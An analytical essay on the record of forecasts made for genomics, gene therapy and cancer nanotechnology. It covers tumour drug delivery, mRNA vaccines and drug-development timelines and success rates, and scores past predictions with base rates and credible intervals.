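Much of the hope for cancer nanotechnology rested on Yasuhiro Matsumura and Hiroshi Maeda's 1986 finding that large molecules accumulate in tumours in mice. They attributed this to the tumours' leaky blood vessels and poor drainage. A particle of the right size should therefore pass from the blood into a tumour and stay there, but not enter healthy tissue.

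*Analysis of nanoparticle delivery to tumours* (2016), by Stefan Wilhelm, Warren Chan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, reviewed ten years of experiments from 117 papers, nearly all on mice. The median share of the injected dose that reached the tumour was 0.7%. Particles carrying a molecule meant to bind to cancer cells did little better than plain ones, at 0.9% compared with 0.6%. Most of the rest goes to the liver and spleen, where immune cells remove foreign particles from the blood.

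Price, Stern and colleagues thought the measure misleading and reanalysed the same data in *A reanalysis of nanoparticle tumor delivery using classical pharmacokinetic metrics* (2020). They used a standard measure from drug research, the total concentration in the tumour over time divided by the same total for the blood. Delivery looked about 100 times better on that measure.

Both calculations can be right. A 0.2-gram tumour makes up 1% of a 20-gram mouse's weight, so a drug that spread evenly through the body would deliver 1% of the dose there. A share of 0.7% therefore suggests that the drug reached the tumour but did not concentrate in it, and is compatible with the tumour getting nearly as much exposure as the blood. A doctor wants to know whether the tumour gets more of the drug than the heart or the bone marrow does, which the percentage of the dose doesn't show. But the 2004 plan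 foresaw particles that would seek out cancer cells and leave most others alone, and neither calculation supports that. People are also harder to treat than mice in this respect, since a 10-gram tumour is about 0.014% of a 70-kilogram patient's weight.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed the low number in 2020, when they compiled 376 data sets and found a median of 0.76%. In the same year Chan's group reported that up to 97% of the particles entering tumours in mice were carried through the cells of the vessel walls rather than passing through gaps, which weakens the original explanation. The group also found that when mice received more than about a trillion particles, the liver's immune cells could not clear them fast enough, and up to 12% of the dose reached the tumour. It is not yet known whether this approach is safe and useful in patients.

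Whichever explanation is right, the imaging target was also difficult because of the tumour's size. A tumour half a millimetre wide has usually not grown its own blood vessels, because its cells can still get oxygen from nearby tissue, so particles that arrive through a tumour's vessels have no way in. The National Cancer Institute noted in 2004 that new tumours do not attract vessels immediately, but in its plan it did not connect this with the goal of seeing 100,000 cells.

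### Gains that were not on the list

The most valuable medical product of nanotechnology so far is probably the lipid nanoparticle, a ball of fatty molecules about 100 nanometres wide that is used in some vaccines. The White House fact sheet of 2000 mentions vaccines once, in a list of things that nanotechnology might change, but none of its seven examples is a vaccine. Roco counts vaccines among the advances that nobody had anticipated.

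The particles protect messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making a particular protein, and deliver it into cells. Enzymes in the body destroy loose mRNA within minutes, and because it is large and negatively charged, it does not pass through cell membranes. Chemists mix it in acid with a lipid that becomes positively charged there, so the two bind and form particles. In the blood the lipid loses its charge, which makes the particle less toxic. A cell swallows the particle into a small compartment, which turns acidic and makes the lipid positively charged again. The lipid then disrupts the compartment's wall, and some of the mRNA escapes into the cell.

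The FDA approved the first drug that used such particles in 2018, for a rare nerve disease. It acts in the liver, where nanoparticles go anyway. In December 2020 regulators authorized two COVID-19 vaccines made of mRNA in lipid nanoparticles, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and people have since received billions of doses. Both vaccines are injected into muscle, so the particles do not have to reach a distant target. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines of all types prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use. The same kind of particle carried the gene editor to KJ Muldoon's liver in 2025.

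The national initiatives' share of the credit for this is debatable. Pieter Cullis's group in Vancouver developed much of the lipid technology, starting from work on fatty bubbles that began well before 2000. The American initiative still includes the vaccines in its accounts. According to Roco, the agencies' regular spending on nanotechnology in 2021 was about $2.1 billion, and federal money for COVID-19 tests, vaccines and devices that used nanotechnology brought the total to almost $3.8 billion.

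Other unplanned gains are mostly tools and materials. In 2004 two physicists in Manchester isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and it soon became the most common subject of nanotechnology papers worldwide. Quantum dots, crystals whose colour depends on their size, produce the colours in many televisions. Sequencing machines that read DNA as it passes through a nanometre-wide pore helped a consortium fill the last gaps in the human genome in 2022. The National Cancer Institute had mentioned such pores in 2004. Its research tools have generally fared better than its plans for patients.

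### The scores

Roco concluded in 2023 that the main predictions of the initiative's planners had come true, and the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, said that summer that its vision "has been realized". Many of the successes Roco lists are in research and spending. The number of scientific papers rose by about 13% a year for 20 years, and the agencies' combined spending on nanotechnology grew as planned in the first decade. The table leaves these out because they are inputs to science or signs of activity. It also leaves out the forecast of 2 million workers, which repeats the revenue forecast in another unit.

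The cancer institute's five-year expectation counts as partly met, though that rating is debatable. Several treatments were in trials by 2009, but most of the milestones in imaging, prevention and treatment monitoring had not been reached.

| Statement | Speaker and date | Due | About | Mark and lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress in a sugar cube; memory a thousand times denser | White House, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Tool | Met on time (for the text of the books) |
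| Products built up from atoms, with less waste | White House, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Tool | Cannot be scored (no measure) |
| Vehicles of material ten times stronger than steel | White House, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 7 years so far) |
| Chips millions of times faster and more efficient | White House, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Tool | Not met (nearly 7 years so far) |
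| Tumours found at a few cells | Clinton, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 7 years so far) |
| Finest contaminants removed from water and air | White House, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Payoff | Cannot be scored (no measure) |
| Solar cells twice as efficient | White House, 2000 (goal) | January 2020 | Tool | Partly met (panels up by about three-quarters) |
| $1 trillion a year of products affected by nanotechnology | Roco, 2001 | 2015 | Payoff | Met on time (2013, on Roco's count of whole products) |
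| Products made of systems of designed molecules | Roco, by 2006 | 2015 | Tool | Not met (nearly 11 years so far) |
| $2.6 trillion a year of products with new nanotechnology | Lux Research, 2004 | 2014 | Payoff | Met late (about 2019, a lag of 5 years, on Roco's count) |
| New nanotechnology in 23% of drugs | Lux Research, 2004 | 2014 | Payoff | Cannot be scored (depends on the definition) |
| 900 billion roubles a year of Russian sales | Russian government, 2008 (goal) | 2015 | Payoff | Met on time (official figures, not adjusted for inflation) |
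| Application for approval of an agent that shows 100,000 cancer cells | National Cancer Institute, 2004 (goal) | July 2009 | Tool | Not met (17 years so far) |
| Most of the cancer plan's work in trials or clinical use | National Cancer Institute, 2004 | July 2009 | Availability | Partly met (mainly treatments) |
| No more suffering or death from cancer | Von Eschenbach, 2003 (goal) | 2015 | Payoff | Not met (nearly 11 years so far) |

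## Why did the benefits come so much later than the tools?

Sequencing machines, gene-carrying viruses and nanoscale particles all worked in laboratories years before they did much for patients. Some reasons were specific to each field, such as the tiny effects of most gene variants or the difficulty of getting particles into a tumour. But every new medicine from the three programmes also had to go through drug development, which takes more than a decade and eliminates most candidates.

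### From a laboratory finding to common use

Development starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity researchers think they can change to treat a disease. Chemists search for a molecule that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is strong enough, lasts long enough in the body and reaches the right tissue. Researchers then test it in animals, mainly for toxicity. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that these steps take about five and a half years and that about 35 of every 100 projects complete them.

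Phase I trials then give the drug to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. Phase II trials test whether it works in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, 47% of drugs succeeded in Phase I between 2014 and 2023, 28% in Phase II and 55% in Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of those submitted. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, or one drug in 15.

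Other counts are higher. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives 10.8%, based on the phases that ended in 2023 (IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them). *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives nearly 14% for 2000 to 2015. The rate varies more by disease than by method of counting. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts it at 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease.

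Most of the failures are biological, meaning that the drug was unsafe, did not work or did not behave in the body as expected. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials had failed in every period since the 1960s, and that 77% of failures were biological. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological. Several of the researchers belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and one works for a company that sells an alternative, but their failure rates agree with the industry's.

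Animal tests predict results in people poorly. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, covers 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for sudden injuries, 20% of which led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose fate the reviewers could establish, three were new drugs approved for the injury in question. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, noted in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* that among 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals, the ones researchers took forward to patients had worked no better in animals than the ones they dropped.

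The trials are also slow. The median time from the first trial in people to the end of development was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If a drug needs three trials in a row, recruitment at that pace takes about four years. The idle time between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Trials have become more complicated too. Researchers measured a median of three outcomes per trial in 2004 and seven in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Two Decades of Rising Protocol Complexity* (2026).

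Regulatory review is fairly short. The FDA aims to decide on an application within about a year, or eight months for priority drugs. After approval, health systems and insurers have to agree to pay. Surveys by the European drug industry found that patients wait an average of about a year and a half after EU approval for a drug to become available, and more than two years in the slowest countries. Many drugs never come into wide use. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved between 2004 and 2011 and found that only 49% appeared even once in a list of the 3,000 top sellers. Some of the others treat rare diseases, so their low sales don't mean they failed.

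### How long promising findings have taken

The industry's figures begin with drugs that a company has already decided to develop, whereas Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues began with the scientific findings. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), they collected 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of the promised technologies in a randomized trial, and 19 had at least one favourable result. Five were licensed, and one of those was widely used.

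Researchers who had not tested a technology in people within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later. Progress to human trials was about eight times as fast when an article had an author who worked in industry, though this may be because companies joined the projects that looked best.

In a 2008 article in Science, quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, the group worked backward. They chose treatments that had each been reported effective in an article with at least 1,000 citations, then looked for the first publication or patent that described each one. The median gap between that first description and the highly cited article was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

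For treatments whose benefits held up in later studies, the median delay was 17 years, compared with 44 for those that later studies contradicted or found weaker. The second group includes vitamin E and oestrogens, which had been available for decades before anyone claimed large new benefits for them. So 17 years is the better guide for a treatment that works. But these figures leave out findings that led nowhere, and they stop at a famous article, which can appear years before a treatment is in common use. The 2003 study followed its 101 articles for only about 20 years, less than the 24-year median, so it may have missed some late successes.

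By coincidence, the most quoted figure for the delay between research and practice is also 17 years. Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren calculated it in 2000 by adding up delays that different studies had measured at different stages, from the submission of an article to the use of its results by doctors. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the whole range would have made the total 17 to 23. Jonathan Grant and colleagues also got 17 years in 2003, for advances in the care of newborn babies, but by tracing citations back through four generations of papers. The three 17-year figures measure different things, and their agreement has made the number look more solid than it is.

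A longer delay lowers the return on research. Economists at Brunel University and elsewhere calculated that, with a 17-year delay, the health gains from British research on heart disease gave a return of 9% a year on the money spent. The return would have been 13% with a 10-year delay and 6% with a 25-year delay.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 the number had fallen roughly a hundredfold. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips), with "Moore" spelt backwards. Over the same 60 years, the tools of drug research had become much better and cheaper.

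They proposed four causes:

- A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, most of which are now cheap. In 1994 about a third of American prescriptions were for generic drugs, and today more than 90% are.
- Regulators became more cautious, especially after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects. Since 1962 American law has required proof that a drug works.
- Companies were profitable enough to answer every problem by spending more.
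- Scientists overestimated how much molecular biology and the automated testing of huge numbers of chemicals would raise the odds that a drug works in people.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that he still thinks the list is broadly right for the years up to 2010. He would no longer single out the regulator, whose caution reflects what society expects. Few people would want doctors to treat patients as they did in the 1950s.

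Scannell now puts more weight on what he calls predictive validity. Before a drug reaches patients, researchers rank it against others using a model of the disease, such as a mouse or a dish of cells. The model has high predictive validity if tests in patients would produce much the same ranking. He calculates that raising the correlation between the two rankings by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many chemicals.

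This would explain how tools could improve while output fell. In the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell argues that diseases with good models, such as bacterial infections and high blood pressure, got good drugs early. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to look for more. Research has therefore moved to Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers, for which the models are poor. The argument is hard to test directly, because nobody knows how good a model was until many drugs have succeeded or failed in people. But it fits the early gene therapy trials for cystic fibrosis, in which nose measurements were misleading.

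Drug research productivity has stopped falling but has not clearly begun to rise. American approvals were 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 and have roughly doubled since, with 46 new molecular entities and 10 new biologics in 2025, according to BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026). Many of the additional drugs are for rare diseases, so each has fewer patients. Scannell describes the number of drugs per dollar as flat. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials, concludes that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive".

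The financial figures are also mixed. For the largest companies, the average cost of developing a drug, counting failures, rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about half after inflation, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. The expected return on their research fell from 10.1% to 1.5% in 2019 and recovered to 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without the new obesity and diabetes drugs. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower cost per drug of $879 million for 2000 to 2018, including failures and the cost of capital.

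### A hundred new targets

Suppose researchers discover 100 promising targets today and start a drug project on each. The table uses the Eli Lilly estimates for the stages before human trials, Norstella's success rates for the later ones, and the 2025 median of ten years for trials and approval.

| Stage | Success rate | Projects left | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 80% | 80 | 1 |
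| Develop it into a promising lead | 75% | 60 | 2.5 |
| Refine the lead into a candidate | 85% | 51 | 4.5 |
| Animal tests | 69% | 35 | 5.5 |
| Phase I | 47% | 17 | |
| Phase II | 28% | 4.6 | |
| Phase III | 55% | 2.5 | |
| Approval | 92% | 2.3 | 15.5 |

The 100 targets yield two or three drugs after about 15 years. Consistent with this timing, Aitken (2024), of the IQVIA Institute, reports 11 to 16 years between the first patent or first volunteer and a drug's launch. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is a 9% chance that none produces a drug. The calculation is probably too optimistic, because the success rates include many drugs for targets that earlier drugs had already proved useful.

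If discovery were instant and never failed, all 100 targets would have a refined candidate on the first day. After animal tests, 69 drugs would enter trials, and about 4.6 would reach the market. The wait would fall from 15.5 years to 11, so a target found in December 2026 would lead to a medicine at the end of 2037. Ten times as many targets would give ten times as many drugs, but would also require ten times as many trials and patients, and the typical drug would still take 11 years.

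Better choices would help as much as faster ones. If discovery got no faster but the success rate in Phase II doubled to 56%, the 100 targets would yield 4.7 drugs. The real gain would probably be larger because, as Scannell points out, a Phase II trial that weeds out more of the useless drugs also raises the success rate in Phase III. But none of this would shorten the trials.

### Imatinib and the COVID-19 vaccines

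Some treatments have gone through trials much faster. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, took less than three years from its first patient, in June 1998, to FDA approval in May 2001. Collins and colleagues presented it, under its early name STI-571, as an example of what gene-based research could do. But the research behind it began 41 years before approval, in 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford saw an abnormally small chromosome in the cells of patients with this leukaemia. By 1990 other scientists had traced it to a fusion of two genes and had shown that the fused gene could cause the disease in mice. Chemists at the company Ciba-Geigy made imatinib in the early 1990s to block the protein that the fused gene produces.

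The trials were short because a single fault caused the disease and the drug's effect was very large. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who received at least 300 milligrams a day, usually within weeks. The FDA approved the drug based on blood and chromosome tests from trials without a comparison group, while a Phase III trial was still running.

The smaller a drug's effect, the more patients a trial needs to detect it. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² patients, where p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect by the usual standard of statistical significance. For a drug that raises the share of patients who respond from 30% to 90%, p is 0.6 and d is 0.6, so 11 patients per group are enough. For a drug that cuts deaths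 over five years from 10% to 9%, each group needs about 13,800 patients, and researchers have to follow them for five years. Most drugs for common diseases are closer to the second case. Collins wrote in 2010 that targeted drugs were the goal most challenged by "long timelines, high failure rates and exorbitant costs", even though he listed imatinib among the successes.

The COVID-19 vaccines were developed even faster. Scientists in China released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. The final trials of the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines both began on 27 July, and about 74,000 people received injections in the two trials. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 170 people fell ill with COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group, so the vaccine was 95% effective. Britain authorized it on 2 December and the United States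 on 11 December.

Much of the work was already done. Scientists had the fatty particles that carry the mRNA and a chemical change, published in 2005, that keeps the mRNA from provoking too strong an immune reaction. They knew from research on MERS, a related disease, how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Doctors could also use trial sites built for research on HIV vaccines.

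Companies then overlapped steps that they usually take in turn. Because governments had agreed to pay whether or not the vaccines worked, companies began each trial phase before the previous one had finished and made millions of doses before they had the results. Regulators reviewed the data as they came in. The trials were also shorter because the virus was spreading quickly, so enough volunteers caught it within months to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups. But regulators had only about two months of follow-up on the typical volunteer when they authorized the vaccines, so doctors learned only later how fast protection fades.

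Money and urgency were not enough for every treatment. In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, hoped to have a vaccine against the AIDS virus ready for testing in about two years. None has yet been licensed, because HIV mutates too fast and hides in the patient's own cells. But a trial can find a modest effect quickly if it is simple and big. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals across Britain compared the cheap steroid dexamethasone with usual care in more than 6,000 patients, and within three months found that it cut deaths from about 26% to 23%.

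Deloitte attributes the speed to flexible regulators, trial plans agreed in advance and coordinated investment, all of which declined as the emergency eased. By 2022 the median development time was back to ten years.

### What more knowledge could remove, and what it could not

More knowledge could prevent most of the failures, because most have biological causes. If researchers knew which proteins cause a disease and had models that responded to drugs as patients do, they would stop testing drugs that could never work. There are early signs of improvement in Phase I, which 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies recently passed (IQVIA, 2026), but that phase mainly tests safety.

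Knowledge can also shorten the wait. In the 1990s doctors learned that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicts who will become ill, and since then companies have been able to test HIV drugs in months instead of waiting for deaths. But researchers need long trials to establish that such a measurement is reliable, and for many diseases, including Alzheimer's, they have only doubtful measurements. Some harms also take years to appear, such as the leukaemia that some children developed two to six years after gene therapy.

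Much of the ten years is due to money and organization. Recruiting patients and waiting between trials take years, and neither depends much on biology. Few companies would start a $100 million trial before seeing the results of the previous one, because 72% of drugs fail in Phase II. Both recruitment and the waits between trials were much shorter in the pandemic trials, when governments bore the risk.

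Changes in the law that still required trials could save less time than people often suppose. Approving every application on the day it arrived would shorten the path by about a year. Quicker decisions about payment could save more than that in some countries. Allowing sales after Phase II would save several years, but on Norstella's figures 45% of the drugs sold this way would have gone on to fail in Phase III.

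People also need time to reorganize their work around a new tool. Scannell borrows an example from the physician David Shaywitz. American factories adopted electricity quickly, but at first they only replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, which still drove each machine through belts and shafts. Productivity rose after owners had spent 20 or 30 years rebuilding factories to give each workstation its own power. Most clinics have not yet reorganized around genetic tests for drug response.

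## What base rates do the three cases give?

Genomics, gene therapy and nanotechnology supply 52 statements that have fallen due and can be scored, of which 38 are forecasts and 14 are goals. Twelve of the 38 forecasts came true on time, a base rate of 32%. That average covers very different results, so it helps to count tool milestones separately and to divide the other statements into two types:

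- Availability and market claims say that a service, product or law will exist, that regulators will approve something, or that sales will reach some amount.
- Health outcomes are changes in patients' health or in the care they ordinarily receive.

### Fourteen more statements

The 52 statements include 14 that are not in the tables for the individual programmes. Five of the 14 are technical goals of the Human Genome Project. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Goals* lists eight such goals, including the finished sequence. Two others, on copying whole genes and on "genomic-scale technologies", cannot be scored because they give no number.

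Scientists met the remaining five goals, usually by a wide margin. They wanted to sequence 500 million letters a year at under 25 cents each, and by November 2002 they were sequencing more than 1,400 million at under 9 cents. They wanted to map 100,000 variants and mapped 3.7 million. They came closest to missing the goal of a physical map, a set of landmarks along the chromosomes, with 30,000 markers. The plan ran to September 1998, and they had 52,000 markers that October, so they had probably passed 30,000 in time. These goals were easier to meet than most forecasts because the planners worked in five-year steps. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*, they revised the first plan in 1993 because the work was going unexpectedly well.

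Three more statements are forecasts about tools. In 1999 Collins expected a draft of 90% of the genome within about a year, and he had it in June 2000. Collins and colleagues expected a consortium to find about a million DNA variants by early 2001, and it published 1.4 million that February. The trade magazine Electronic Design carried a forecast that by 2015 silicon transistors would shrink to about 10 nanometres and work with molecular or other nanoscale systems. Chip makers shrank the narrowest parts of a transistor to that size but did not add the molecular systems, so the forecast was partly met.

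Collins made two more forecasts about patients. He expected gene therapy to succeed for a few conditions by 2010, and GEN dates that success to the American approvals of 2017 and 2019. Regulators in Europe and the United States had together approved treatments for a few conditions by the end of 2017, seven years later than he forecast. He also predicted, on his slides, that the diagnosis of mental illness would be transformed by 2020, but psychiatrists still diagnose it from symptoms.

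The last four statements are sales forecasts for gene therapy. In 1994 the research firm Frost & Sullivan predicted that the market would begin in 1997 and reach $2.6 billion a year by 2000, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gene Therapy Market "Will Emerge in 1997"* (1994). In 1995 another firm, Technology Catalysts International, estimated sales of $7 billion to $28 billion by 2000 and a market of almost $50 billion by 2010, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gene Therapy Prospects Strong, Says Tech Catalysts Study* (1995).

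In 2004, China was still the only country that had approved a gene therapy (BioWorld (2004)). Frost & Sullivan nevertheless forecast that sales would grow 68.3% a year to reach $5.74 billion in 2011 (PharmaVOICE (2008)). That growth rate implies sales of about $700 million in 2007, when neither Europe nor the United States had approved a gene therapy.

In 2021, Zolgensma became the first gene therapy to earn more than $1 billion in a year, according to Cell & Gene's *Catalysts of Change*. Combined sales of the main products, including CAR-T, exceeded $2.6 billion in 2021, $5.74 billion in 2024 and $7 billion in about 2025, still far below the $50 billion.

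Another 22 statements do not count towards the base rates. Fourteen of them cannot be scored because they have no date or measure, or describe only a possibility. Eight of the fourteen appear in the programme tables. The other six are the two genome goals without numbers, two statements in Electronic Design, Collins's suggestion that altering inherited genes could look safe by 2020, and Clinton's remark that it was "conceivable" that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation.

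Eight statements are not yet due. Four are from the programme tables. Three are from Collins, who forecast a computer model of a human cell and a full catalogue of ageing genes by 2030, and gene-based treatments for most diseases by 2040. The eighth is from a survey of 1,430 rare-disease researchers, who expected genetic therapies to be the standard of care for rare genetic diseases before 2036 (cited in Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, *Promises Past and Future*, 2025).

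### The combined table

The brackets give the year each item was due. For late items, the second number is the lag in years, and for unmet items it is the years overdue so far, rounded.

| Type and mark | Forecasts | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, met on time | Draft genome (2000); a million DNA variants (2001); finished genome (2003); first genes for common illnesses (2008); genome under $1,000 (2015); genomes of 1,000 organisms (2020) | Genetic map (1995); physical map (1998); sequencing speed and cost (2003); 100,000 variants (2003); four laboratory organisms (2003); human sequence (2005); Library of Congress in a sugar cube (2020) |
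| Tool, partly met | 10-nanometre transistors working with molecular systems (2015) | Solar cells twice as efficient (2020) |
| Tool, not met | Genetic basis of most diseases understood (2010, 16); products made of designed molecules (2015, 11) | Agent that shows 100,000 cancer cells (2009, 17); chips millions of times faster (2020, 7) |
| Availability or market, met on time | Tests for a dozen conditions, ways to reduce risk, embryo diagnosis, unequal access, ban on genetic discrimination (all 2010); $1 trillion of nanotechnology products (2015) | 900 billion roubles of Russian sales (2015) |
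| Availability or market, met late | Gene therapy sales of $2.6 billion (2000, 21), $7 billion (2000, 25) and $5.74 billion (2011, 13); $2.6 trillion of nanotechnology products (2014, 5) | None |
| Availability or market, partly met | Most of the cancer nanotechnology plan in trials or use (2009); 10 to 20 US approvals a year (2025) | None |
| Availability or market, not met | Gene therapy sales of almost $50 billion (2010, 16); gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension and mental illness (2020, 6); six times as many drugs (2020, 6); no US gene therapy for an immune deficiency (wrong since 2025) | Vehicles of material ten times stronger than steel (2020, 7) |
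| Health, met on time | None | None |
| Health, met late | Gene therapy for a few conditions (2010, 7) and for many ailments (2015, 8) | None |
| Health, partly met | Care like John's (2010); treatment transformed, drug-response testing standard, every tumour profiled (all 2020) | None |
| Health, not met | Routine gene therapy for cystic fibrosis (1999, 27); genetic medicine in primary care (2010, 16); genetic prediction in the mainstream (2011, 15); a genome in each medical record, far fewer toxic reactions, several hundred diseases curable, diagnosis of mental illness transformed (all 2020, 6) | No deaths from cancer (2015, 11); tumours found at a few cells (2020, 7) |

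Six of the nine tool forecasts came true on time (67%), compared with six of the 16 availability and market claims (38%) and none of the 13 health forecasts.

The middle group contains two kinds of forecast with different records. Five of the eight about services, approvals and laws came true on time, and all five were on one Collins slide. Of the eight about sales or new drugs, only the trillion-dollar forecast for nanotechnology came true on time. Sales, new drugs and health outcomes are all payoffs, so one of the 21 payoff forecasts came true on time (5%), compared with 67% of the forecasts about tools.

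### How late the late ones were

Two of the tool forecasts have not come true after 11 and 16 years, one came only partly true, and none came true late. Technical forecasts in these programmes either came true by their date or have not yet come true.

Two of the health forecasts came true seven and eight years late. These lags can't be taken as typical because they exclude the forecasts that are still unmet, whose lags so far are only minimums.

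The seven health forecasts that fell due in 2020 are too recent to show lags of more than about six years. For the six that fell due earlier, the lags are 7, 8, at least 15, at least 16, at least 16 (for the full version of John's care) and at least 27 years. The median is at least 15 years, about as long as drug developers need to get from a new target to an approved medicine.

The same method works for the five sales forecasts that missed their dates. Four of the lags are 5, 13, 21 and 25 years, and the fifth is at least 16 years and still running. The median is therefore between 16 and 21 years.

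### What 13 cases can show

The next health forecast could still succeed despite the record of 0 out of 13. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, estimates the chance of success after k successes in n cases as (k + 1) / (n + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure. For health outcomes that gives (0 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 1/15, or about 7%.

A credible interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. Given the record and a starting assumption, the 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the long-run share of forecasts like these 13 that come true on time. Laplace's assumption is that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at a case.

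The record makes low shares much more likely than high ones. If the true share were 5%, 13 misses in a row would happen about half the time (0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51). At 20% they would happen about once in 18 times, and at 50% about once in 8,000. If we weight every possible share by its probability of producing 13 misses, the probability that the true share is below x is 1 − (1 − x)^14. This equals 2.5% when x is 0.2% and 97.5% when x is 23%, which are the two ends of the interval.

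| Type | Forecasts scored | Met on time | Rule of succession | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool milestones | 9 | 6 | 64% | 35% to 88% |
| Availability and market claims | 16 | 6 | 39% | 18% to 62% |
| Health outcomes | 13 | 0 | 7% | 0.2% to 23% |

If the forecasts are independent of one another, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the rates for tools and health, because their intervals do not overlap. The interval for tools is so wide that the true rate could be only slightly above one in three.

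The starting assumption matters most where there are no successes. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure to the record, so it gives a 50% chance before any cases are counted. That is generous to a forecast that doctors will soon practise a new kind of medicine. Another common choice adds half a success and half a failure, which lowers the health estimate from 7% to about 4%.

### Changing the doubtful marks

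The mark for the trillion-dollar forecast depends on counting whole products at full price. It would be "not met" if only the nanomaterials, tools and devices counted. Even by the programme's own method, the timing is close. *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) put the market at about $250 billion in 2009. Growth of 25% a year, the average rate Roco later reported, would bring it to about $950 billion in 2015.

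Collins's forecast that tests would be "available" came true because companies sold them, although the heart-disease score that Paynter's group tested added nothing to what doctors already knew. A reader who counts only useful tests would mark that forecast "not met". The same reader would also reject the forecast about ways to reduce risk, because these were mostly diet and exercise.

Some of the marks for health may be too harsh. Collins himself judged that many primary-care providers had started practising genetic medicine by 2010. By then, gene therapy had also helped patients in trials for several rare diseases, which could count as success for "a few conditions".

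| Change | Tools | Availability and market | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks as in the combined table | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| Trillion-dollar forecast not met | 6 of 9 (67%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| Collins's tests and ways to reduce risk not met | 6 of 9 (67%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| Both of these changes | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 of 16 (19%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
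| Goals counted as forecasts | 13 of 19 (68%) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Generous marks for two health forecasts | 6 of 9 (67%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| "Partly met" counted as met | 7 of 9 (78%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 4 of 13 (31%) |

The middle column changes most, from 50% to 19%, so its base rate is the least reliable of the three. Counting goals hardly changes anything, even though agencies can set goals they do not expect to reach. This is because the genome project's modest technical goals offset the White House's ambitious ones.

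Two entries in the middle group do not promise a benefit. Collins predicted that access would stay unequal, and the gene therapy researcher David Bodine predicted that an approval would probably never come. Without them the share is 5 of 14, or 36%.

The definition of gene therapy does not affect the on-time share for health, because Anderson's forecast for "many ailments" came true late even without counting CAR-T. *Active near-term pipeline for single-administration gene therapies* (2025), by the actuarial firm Milliman, lists at least ten diseases with an approved one-time treatment in the United States by May 2025, almost ten years after Anderson's date.

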